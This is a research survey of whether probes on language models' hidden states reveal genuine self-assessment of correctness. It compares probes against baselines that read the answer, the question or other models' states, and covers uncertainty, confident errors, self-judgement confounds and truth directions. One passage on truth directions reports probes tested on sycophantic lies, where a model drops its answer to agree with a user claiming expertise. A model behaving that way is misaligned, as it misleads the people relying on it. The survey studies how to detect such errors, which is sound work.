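A probe could predict correctness from a hidden state's information about the question and the text, even if the model had no estimate of its own reliability. To find out how often this happens, researchers compare probes with predictors that use only the written answer, only the question, or only another model's hidden states.

### What the written answer gives away

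Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write the conclusion that followed from a set of logical premises. Two frontier language models graded the conclusions and agreed on at least 99% of them. The researchers then trained some classifiers on hidden states and others on ten simple features of the written answer, such as length, format and completeness.

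For a 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading and 0.970 under lenient grading. The hidden states reached only 0.818 and 0.837, and adding them to the ten features did not improve the prediction. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so failures were often obvious from the text of the answer. The hidden states may still have contained a self-assessment, but this kind of experiment could not detect it.

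Crude grading can worsen the problem by creating a signal that has little to do with correctness. When Villuri and colleagues graded by keyword overlap, 15.7% of the answers counted as correct, compared with 5.5% under the judges' strict grading. Keyword overlap depends partly on surface features such as length, so anything that tracks those features can predict the grades. With keyword grading, the probe scored 0.856 and the ten features 0.870. The false signal also carried over to new test data, although researchers often treat such transfer as a sign that a probe has found something real.

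*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) documents the same problem in established error-detection methods. Many studies mark an answer as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, which penalises long answers even when they are right. A method that measures how consistent the hidden states are across sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.873 with overlap grades when Mistral 7B answered real Google queries. The AUROC fell to 0.669 with grades from a language model, which agreed much better with human graders. Simple measures of answer length often did as well as more complex methods, including semantic entropy. The inflation was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, and it shrank when the prompt included worked examples that showed the expected answer format.

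### A test with a one-word answer

Villuri and colleagues limited the model's written answer to one word to remove clues from it. They used 600 short arguments combining 30 logical structures with 20 topics. The model read the premises and a proposed conclusion, then answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation, for a total of 1,200 trials.

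Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time and was right in exactly half the trials. Its answer was correct exactly when the conclusion was valid, so a probe that detects validity also detects correctness here. A linear probe, tested only on logical structures it had not been trained on, reached an AUROC of 0.964. The model's own logit margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, reached 0.887 without a trained probe.

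Some of the probe's success came from false conclusions that sounded implausible. Without the premises, a probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.817. In trials where the false conclusion used the same words as the true one but swapped two roles, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model must therefore have compared the conclusion with the premises, even though its answers did not show this.

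### From hidden state to margin to answer

Villuri and colleagues explain the gap between the probe and the answers with an argument about information loss. If the model can choose only between YES and NO, it computes its answer in two steps:

final hidden state → logit margin → answer

The margin is m = u · h, where h is the final hidden state and u is the difference between the output weights for YES and NO. The model answers YES if m is positive and NO if it is negative. Computing the margin reduces h to a single number, and the answer depends only on that number's sign. Neither step can add information about correctness, so the best possible prediction of correctness from the margin cannot be better than the best possible prediction from h, and the best possible prediction from the answer cannot be better than either.

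This argument does not show how much information each step loses. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The margins separate the two kinds perfectly, but all four are positive, so the model outputs YES every time. A threshold of 4 instead of 0 would make every answer correct.

Qwen3-0.6B was close to this example. Its average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and no margin was negative. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold using 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median margin worked just as well, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt also raised accuracy to about 81%. They moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations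 of zero and largely preserved the ranking of the trials.

The pattern held across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, with accuracy falling as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). The threshold was much better placed in larger Qwen3 models, and the probe added less to their margins.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
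| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when answering freely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. The 8B model's probe beat the model's margin by only 0.008 before rounding. Even so, probing recovered a little information missing from the answers. On the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, a probe was right 63% of the time.

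Villuri and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that most of what other studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Gekhman and colleagues' 40% gap compared how well different scores rank answers, and moving a threshold cannot change a ranking. Gekhman and colleagues also used questions with open-ended answers, while Villuri and colleagues used artificial logic problems with a yes-or-no reply.

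### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are uninformative, comparing the probe with the margin helps identify the reason. If the margin ranks the trials well, the model is miscalibrated, and a new threshold can repair its answers. If the probe does well but the margin is near chance, the information is concealed, and only someone with access to the hidden states can use it. If both are near chance, the information is absent, at least in a form a linear probe can detect.

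The 0.6B model's logic results mostly reflect miscalibration, with a small concealed part. To check that the comparison would also show when information was absent, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Each false position was the true end of another path, so the position alone could not reveal that it was false. The 0.6B model again always output YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no information to recover. On paths of two or three moves, they scored 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests that the model had partly computed the position but that much of this information did not reach the margin.

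One result fits none of the three cases. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, which means it ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because the model has attached the wrong letter to each verdict.

### What the question gives away

Even before the model answers, a probe can exploit the question, as the prompt-length result for Qwen3-4B's programs showed. In Villuri and colleagues' writing task, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed every probe that read the hidden states before the answer.

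*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) measured this effect with a text encoder, a small network that turns a question into a vector. It has only 22.7 million weights, so it can store few of the answers, and it has no access to the model being tested. Still, a classifier using the encoder's vectors predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

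Seo and colleagues describe several shortcuts that make this possible. A model may be better at science than at history, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the topic. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones. Some answer keys are also incomplete. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for example, other correct answers count as wrong, and a classifier can learn which types of question have incomplete keys.

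On one dataset, ParaRel, the researchers removed the topic shortcut by testing the classifiers on topics that were not in the training data. The text encoder's AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.576. A small neural network reading Llama's hidden states fell from 0.888 to 0.703, so its lead over the encoder grew from about 0.06 to 0.13. Much of the original 0.888 could therefore be reached from the question alone, but the hidden states also contained information that the encoder lacked. That information need not be specific to Llama, because a larger outside model might identify difficult questions that this tiny encoder misses.

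### A benchmark that separates ignorance from recency

A probe can also predict many errors just by detecting a recent year, if the test mixes famous old facts with events from after the model's training. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* introduces ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions designed to prevent this. It includes 153 questions about obscure facts from before the training cutoff, such as who won the best actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B got two-thirds of these wrong, although the answers were probably in its training data.

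The study compares each probe with the best of four baselines. The simplest uses only the words of the question, and the one with the most information also uses the question's topic and whether the question is well known, obscure or recent. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's predictions of correctness were more accurate than the best baseline's by 2.4 percentage points across all questions and by 3.0 points on those from before the cutoff. On the obscure questions, they were 2.5 points less accurate. All three differences were within the variation between test sets, so this experiment provides no clear evidence that the hidden state adds information beyond what the baselines use.

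On two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the Llama 3.2 3B probe beat the best baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, while the Qwen3-1.7B probe beat it by only 4.4 and 9.6. Model size does not explain the difference, because the probe for the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals, which counted as failures, do not explain it either. Without them, the Llama probe still beat the best baseline by 20.8 and 17.7 points.

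Training may explain the difference. During post-training, Meta taught Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, while Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes no such stage. But the two families differ in many other ways, and the study did not compare versions of one model with and without this training. The study does show that a negative result for one small model may not hold for another.

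The hidden state was more informative about refusals. The probe on Qwen3-1.7B distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers 7.4 points more accurately than the best baseline. This signal is less surprising than a correctness signal would be, because the model itself produces the refusal, while correctness also depends on facts about the world.

When the researcher pushed the hidden state strongly in the refusal direction, 97% of 30 previously wrong answers began with typical refusal wording, such as "As of". Only 30% became actual refusals, and forcing the model to start with such wording had about the same effect. The direction therefore mainly controls how the reply begins. Pushing the state in the correctness direction had no comparable effect.

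### A right and a wrong answer to the same question

Baselines can account only for the kinds of question difficulty that researchers think to measure. Gekhman and colleagues controlled for every kind, including those nobody had measured, by comparing two answers to the same question.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applies this test to Ouro-RLTT, a looped transformer with 2.6 billion weights. It runs the same stack of 48 layers four times for each token. The model solved short logic puzzles by reasoning about whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

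Earlier versions of the study read the hidden states just before the line headed "final answer" and described the result as a prediction made before the answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. The new version reads only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excludes answers that state a conclusion in those tokens. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to the same tokens.

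Most of this lead disappeared on a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, for which Kirin added facts about each question, such as the length of the proof, to the baseline. The baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement, −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero.

The comparison within questions gave a clearer result. Across 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

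But the visible text could explain this result. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. Both this classifier and the probe may have detected how soon an answer reached its conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion sooner. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where it did and in 52% of the others. Kirin made this check after seeing the main result, so it needs confirmation on new data.

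The effect did not clearly appear elsewhere. The probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 pairs of answers to grade-school word problems and in 57% of 102 pairs from another version of Ouro, neither clearly above chance. Orgad and colleagues' probe chose among 30 answers to the same question, but a good reader with only the text might have done as well.

### Another model's hidden states

The strongest baseline for a probe on a model's own hidden states is a probe on another capable model's hidden states, because that model can represent difficulty in ways that no list of features captures. If the second probe predicts the first model's success just as well, the first probe's accuracy does not show that the model has privileged knowledge.

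*Generalized Correctness Models* found no advantage for language models trained to predict their own success, but part of its evidence is weak. Llama3-70B predicted its own success from the question alone with 77.6% accuracy, and the equivalent figure for Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2%. Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have done about as well.

The study's other results are more informative. Qwen3-8B predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.867 when the researchers trained it on the records of eight models, including its own, and 0.835 when they trained it only on its own record. The version trained on eight models also did better on Phi-3-mini than a version trained specifically on Phi-3-mini (0.876 against 0.853), even though Phi-3-mini was not among the eight. If a model's knowledge of itself were the main source of information, learning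 about other models should not have helped so much.

A similar pattern appears in models that process images and text. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) tests ways to detect when a model has marked the wrong object in a picture. A score from the model itself had an AUROC of 0.849, but a score from another model reached 0.814.

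### Why agreement hides privileged knowledge

Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons can miss privileged knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose Llama's hidden states reveal perfectly whether Llama will succeed, but contain no information specific to Qwen. If the two models both succeed or both fail on 80 of 100 questions, a probe on Llama's states can still predict Qwen's success correctly on those 80. A probe on Qwen's own states might do no better overall, even if both models had privileged knowledge. But on the other 20 questions, the probe on Llama's states would be wrong every time.

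Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions and also tested them separately on the questions where the two models disagreed. Training on the disagreements alone would have spoiled the test, because the probe could then learn to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

Across all questions combined, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over other models' states in predicting its success. Gemma's states predicted Gemma's success on factual questions better than the other models' states did, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' success. This suggests that Gemma's states represent questions better in general.

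On factual questions where the models disagreed, each model's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The size of this advantage is easy to misread. The figure of about 5% that the researchers report is not a gain in accuracy but the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's own states beat the best outside states on TriviaQA by 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. That is 6.8% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, which implies AUROCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's own states and 0.50 for the outside states. So on questions that only some of the models answered correctly, even Gemma's own states predicted its success only slightly better than chance. Using the best layer instead of the average raised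 the advantage to 0.081.

The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. A probe that has learned to recognise when Llama will succeed will predict Qwen's success wrongly when the two disagree, and this may account for part of the gap. But this could happen only if Llama's states contained information specific to Llama, which would also be privileged knowledge.

In mathematics, probes on a model's own states had no advantage over probes on another model's states, even on problems where the two models disagreed. On GSM1K, a set of 1,000 grade-school problems, the other model's states usually did better, although the models in each pair disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that a mathematics problem's difficulty lies mostly in its structure, which any capable model can represent. Memorised facts, by contrast, vary from model to model.

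The layer-by-layer results support this account. For factual questions, the advantage was near zero in early layers and became reliable about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, where other research has found that models retrieve facts. The signal may therefore indicate whether the model has retrieved something, not whether what it retrieved is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that methods based on internal states had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.69 on false answers that Llama had recalled in the same way as facts.

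The two studies are compatible because *Generalized Correctness Models* tested all questions together, and in such a test agreement between models can easily hide an advantage as small as the one Ashuach and colleagues found. Both results imply that most of what predicts a model's success is not specific to that model. Other kinds of self-knowledge may be stronger. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations from models of other families that gave the same answers.

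Privileged knowledge would not show that a model represents its own states as such. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares the case to sentiment analysis. A model computes a text's sentiment in its hidden states, but nobody takes this as evidence that it is examining those states.

They also re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B learned, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels that researchers had derived from its hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well or better. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell nearly to that of always giving the more common label.

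### Controls for a convincing probe study

No single comparison excludes every rival explanation. A study that claims to have found self-assessment in hidden states needs most of these controls:

- Grades that depend on meaning, with a sample checked by hand. The limit on answer length matters too. Kirin found that 61% of Ouro's answers to word problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, but that 94% of its readable answers were right with a limit of 448.
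- A reading position chosen without using the answer key. If the study claims to predict success in advance, the text up to that point must not already state the answer.
- A baseline that uses the visible text, including a trained language model that reads exactly the same tokens as the probe.
- A baseline that uses the question's length, topic, format, date and difficulty, together with comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question.
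- The model's own log-probabilities and logit margin, with the threshold fitted on separate data.
- Probes on the hidden states of other capable models, tested on questions where the models disagree.
- Test data that differ in kind from the training data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) holds out whole problems and, separately, whole types of error. Researchers should also choose the layer using training data only.
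- Cases where the model's verdict on its answer conflicts with the answer key, since Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that probes trained on correctness often follow the verdict instead.
- At least two model families with different post-training, because the results for Qwen and Llama can differ so much.

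## Does the signal track correctness, uncertainty or the model's own opinion?

Even if a probe detects something internal, beyond what can be inferred from the question and the text, the labels used to train it do not establish what it detects. A model's correct answers also tend to be the ones it gives consistently, would endorse if asked, and recalls from well-learned facts. A probe trained to separate correct from incorrect answers could therefore be detecting correctness or any of these other properties. Researchers distinguish between them by looking for answers that have some of these properties but not others.

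### Probes trained on uncertainty

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, but computing it requires sampling about ten answers to every question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to predict it from a single hidden state. They sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state of one separate, greedily decoded answer. The training needs no answer key because the label reflects only how much the model's answers vary in meaning.

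For short answers, the probes predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer, which fits Nakkiran and colleagues' argument that a calibrated model needs a forecast of its own answers. Some of the highest scores came from a shortcut in a biology dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to such questions have little room to differ in meaning, so a probe could do well just by recognising the format.

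A further test makes it less likely that the probes relied only on such shortcuts. Adding a passage containing the answer to each trivia question raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy estimates fell too, although its training data included no prompts with passages.

Kossen and colleagues used these probes to detect errors. On familiar datasets, the probes did about as well as probes trained directly on correctness. On unfamiliar datasets, they did better in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world, so a probe trained on correctness may learn patterns that hold only in its training data. If so, much of the signal that carries over from one set of questions to another may be uncertainty.

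### Confident errors

A signal that tracks uncertainty cannot catch errors the model is certain about. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original. Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples on science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller models, or slightly more.

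To compare detection methods fairly, the researchers built two tests with the same number of wrong answers, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only varying errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two datasets (science questions and trivia).

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
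| Probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model's probe | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, and its score often fell below 0.5 because some correct answers vary between samples. The probes got worse, as expected if they partly detect uncertainty, but they stayed well above chance. Hidden states therefore contain some information about correctness that repeated sampling does not reveal.

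The last row shows the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose. A second model reads the first model's answer, a separate probe reads the second model's hidden states, and the two probes' scores are combined:

score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × second model's probe

The weight on the second model's probe, λ, comes from validation data. Using a second model can help because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a probe on the model's own hidden states scored 0.825 and a probe on Llama 3.1 70B's scored 0.874. When Qwen2.5-72B was the second model, the best λ was 1, so the 7B model's own hidden states added nothing.

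*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) repeats the test on harder material. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered numerical questions about company filings, and an answer counted as confident if eight resamples all agreed with it. On the larger dataset, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. Linear probes detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best of the other methods, which were P(True) and several measures of token probability.

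Two of Wang's controls make the lead less impressive. A probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights scored 0.625 in a pilot on all answers, so some of the probes' success probably came from surface features of the text. A probe that read the hidden state before the model began to answer recovered most of the advantage. Much of the signal on confident errors may therefore be a prediction that the question is hard, and only a small part may come from the answer itself.

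### Features for uncertainty and features for error

In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to look for the two properties separately. They asked the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities for the four answer letters. For a clean contrast, they compared only the most confident quarter of the answers with the least confident quarter.

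A feature counted as an uncertainty feature if it was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones, since this comparison holds correctness fixed. A feature counted as an incorrectness feature if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones. In Llama, 700 features passed only the uncertainty test, 255 passed only the incorrectness test, and 102 passed both.

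The researchers then set features to zero at the last token and measured the effect on the model's answers. Suppressing one pure uncertainty feature in a late layer cut Llama's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. But 63 of the 160 features tested could be suppressed together with little change in accuracy.

Patel and colleagues measured how 137 pure incorrectness features in Llama affected accuracy. For 68% of them the change was near zero, and the average change was −0.03 points. They conclude that the model has features that track its errors but do not influence its answers. However, some of these features may be flukes, because the researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. Classifiers that used only pure incorrectness features also predicted correctness at close to chance. When the researchers split the answers at the median level of confidence,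 only 7.5% of these features stayed in the category, and most of the rest moved to the mixed group. The evidence that Llama has features that track only errors is therefore weak.

The mixed features were more informative. Suppressing 55 of them together raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and reduced its average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205, while suppressing random features changed almost nothing. Despite the gain in accuracy, the intervention probably did harm, because it left the model badly overconfident. An average entropy of 0.205 implies that the model gave its preferred letter a probability of at least 81% on average, far above its 63% accuracy.

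Three mixed features from one middle layer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 achieved by the entropy of Llama's output probabilities. Llama's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% when it answered only the 53% of questions to which a classifier using these features gave at least a 60% chance of success. When Llama could choose "I don't know" as a fifth option, it answered 91% of the questions and got 64% of those right. The features therefore seem to carry uncertainty that is already visible in the output but that the model does not use when choosing whether to answer.

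### Right or wrong, endorsed or rejected

A probe could also be detecting the model's opinion of its own answer. To test this, Lu looked for answers whose correctness the model misjudged.

The experiment used four models with 7 to 14 billion weights: two versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model gave eight answers to every question in a set of mathematics problems and a set of film questions whose answers are actors' names. For each model, Lu kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly, picked one right and one wrong answer to each, and saved the hidden state at each answer's last token. Lu then asked the model in a separate prompt whether each answer was correct, and kept only pairs with clear verdicts, where the probability of "yes" for each answer was at least 70% or at most 30%.

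Crossing correctness with the verdict gives four cells:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Both signals high | Correctness high, self-judgement low |
| Wrong answer | Correctness low, self-judgement high | Both signals low |

If a probe scores correct answers that the model endorses above wrong answers that it rejects, the probe could be tracking either correctness or the model's own opinion. Only answers where the two conflict can distinguish these explanations. A probe that tracks correctness should score correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses, while one that tracks the model's opinion should do the reverse.

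A probe can end up tracking the model's opinion of its answers without being trained on that opinion. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for endorsed answers and −2 for rejected ones. If the model endorses 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the average state is (1, 1.2) for right answers and (−1, −0.4) for wrong ones. A probe that uses the difference between these averages, (2, 1.6), as its direction gives a score of 1.2 to a wrong but endorsed answer, at (−1, 2), and −1.2 to a right but rejected one, at (1, −2).

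In Lu's models, the signal followed the model's own opinion more than correctness when the two conflicted. Lu computed a direction from one set of questions by subtracting the average state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. He then tested it on answers from a second set that were either wrong but endorsed by the model or right but rejected. He did this for four models and repeated it with the sets swapped, which made eight tests. In all eight, the direction ranked the wrong but endorsed answers above the right but rejected ones, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874.

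He then separated the two influences. The self-judgement direction compares endorsed and rejected answers within each level of correctness, and the correctness direction compares right and wrong answers within each verdict:

self-judgement direction = ½ [(right endorsed − right rejected) + (wrong endorsed − wrong rejected)]

correctness direction = ½ [(right endorsed − wrong endorsed) + (right rejected − wrong rejected)]

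Each term stands for the average hidden state in that cell. On the conflict cells of the other question set, the self-judgement direction predicted the verdict in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance every time, with AUROCs of 0.167 to 0.441. Even on new questions from the same set, it beat chance only for Llama on mathematics. The contrast between the two directions remained when Lu controlled for the answer's probability and length.

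A score below chance means that the supposed correctness direction still tracked the model's verdict, possibly because a yes-or-no label is too coarse. If a model endorses its right answers more firmly than its wrong ones, comparing right and wrong answers with the same verdict doesn't fully remove the effect of its opinion.

Lu's conflict cells contain only answers that the model confidently misjudged. If a model bases its verdict on a real but fallible internal estimate of correctness, that estimate will usually be wrong in these cases. The result is therefore compatible with real self-assessment, but it is evidence against a second, more accurate signal that the verdict ignores, at least one that a simple average can find and that carries over to other tasks.

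Lu's sample cannot show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use, since it contains only questions that a model sometimes gets right and judgements that it makes confidently. The directions are differences between averages, so a nonlinear probe or one trained for a specific task might still detect correctness. All the models are fairly small, and nobody has yet tested the effect of changing their hidden states along these directions.

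In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged to the answers the model gave after a user replied. When the user simply asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, it repeated its mistake on 80 trivia questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that the probe tracks which answer the model is sticking to, whether or not it is true. Results on questions left out of the probe's training gave some support for this in Llama 3 8B but not in four other models, so the effect may be peculiar to Qwen2.5-7B.

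### Recall and truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that hidden states mainly indicate whether a model is recalling something. If a model has often read "Barack Obama" near "Chicago", that association can produce a true statement about where he studied or a false one about where he was born. If the model knows nothing about an obscure person, it may instead guess a city while barely using the name.

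To distinguish these two kinds of error, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted an error as "associated" with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

In the model's later layers, the hidden states for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors overlapped with correct answers. A probe on the last token separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Mistral 7B. For associated errors, the figures were 0.69 and 0.63. The probability of the answer scored 0.86 on Llama's unassociated errors but was no better than chance on its associated ones.

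Some of this overlap is there by definition, because associated errors are defined as those that depend on the subject in the same way as correct answers do. To check this, the researchers disrupted the hidden states instead of the attention between tokens, and again found that associated errors behaved like correct answers. The probes stayed somewhat above chance, so recall does not explain the whole signal. The study covers only short factual completions.

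Associated errors matter in practice because they are more common on subjects that people ask about. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, but only 1% of its answers about the least popular. Training Llama to refuse also worked less well on these errors. After it was trained to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. The same training on associated errors produced a refusal rate of only 33%.

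### One truth direction or many

If a model had a single general signal of correctness, a direction learned from one task should work on others. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that no such direction exists. They trained linear probes on answers from Qwen2.5-7B and two other models to questions in seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions but mostly failed between less similar tasks.

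To explain this, the researchers compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and more similar pairs transferred better (correlation 0.59). When the researchers limited each probe to a few of the hidden state's numbers, probes for different tasks mostly used different numbers. A probe trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh, and neither did a more complex classifier with 16 small networks.

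"Orthogonal" overstates some of these results. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 would indicate substantial shared structure. The directions are closer to orthogonal in other models. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from a science test, the biology questions in MMLU and a set of common misconceptions. Across five models, no similarity exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value.

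Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and task-specific truth directions. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on true and false claims of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes were close to chance (about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including the sycophantic lies.

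Ying and colleagues also found a better way to predict transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension equally, even though hidden states barely vary along most of them. The researchers therefore weighted the dimensions by how much the test data vary:

similarity = (a · Σb) / √[(a · Σa)(b · Σb)]

Here a and b are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the data have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary similarity is −0.8, which makes the directions look nearly opposite. The weighted similarity is 0.998, because the dimension on which they disagree hardly affects any score.

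The weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Low cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that two probes detect different things. However, the 98% figure is limited evidence about the model, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely match those of an accurate probe will also be accurate.

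The two studies disagree more about what counts as one direction than about the data. Azizian and colleagues also trained a single probe on all seven datasets, and it did only slightly worse than the separate probes. They explain this without assuming a shared signal, because adding up the separate probes worked about as well. If one task's signal lies along the first dimension and another's along the second, the direction (1, 1) can detect both. Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be such a sum.

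Their steering experiment supports the same conclusion. They moved Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states along each direction and measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Most task-specific directions strengthened the preference, by about 0.05 in log-probability, while the general direction weakened it by about 0.07. Both effects were small, and the test questions were similar to some of the task-specific training sets. So a direction can be useful for monitoring many tasks even if the model does not use it on any of them.

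Ying and colleagues' five main datasets consist of claims that another model or earlier researchers wrote, whereas Azizian and colleagues probed models' own answers. The evidence for a broad direction is therefore strongest for recognising falsehoods in general, while the evidence for task-specific directions is more relevant to how models assess their own answers.

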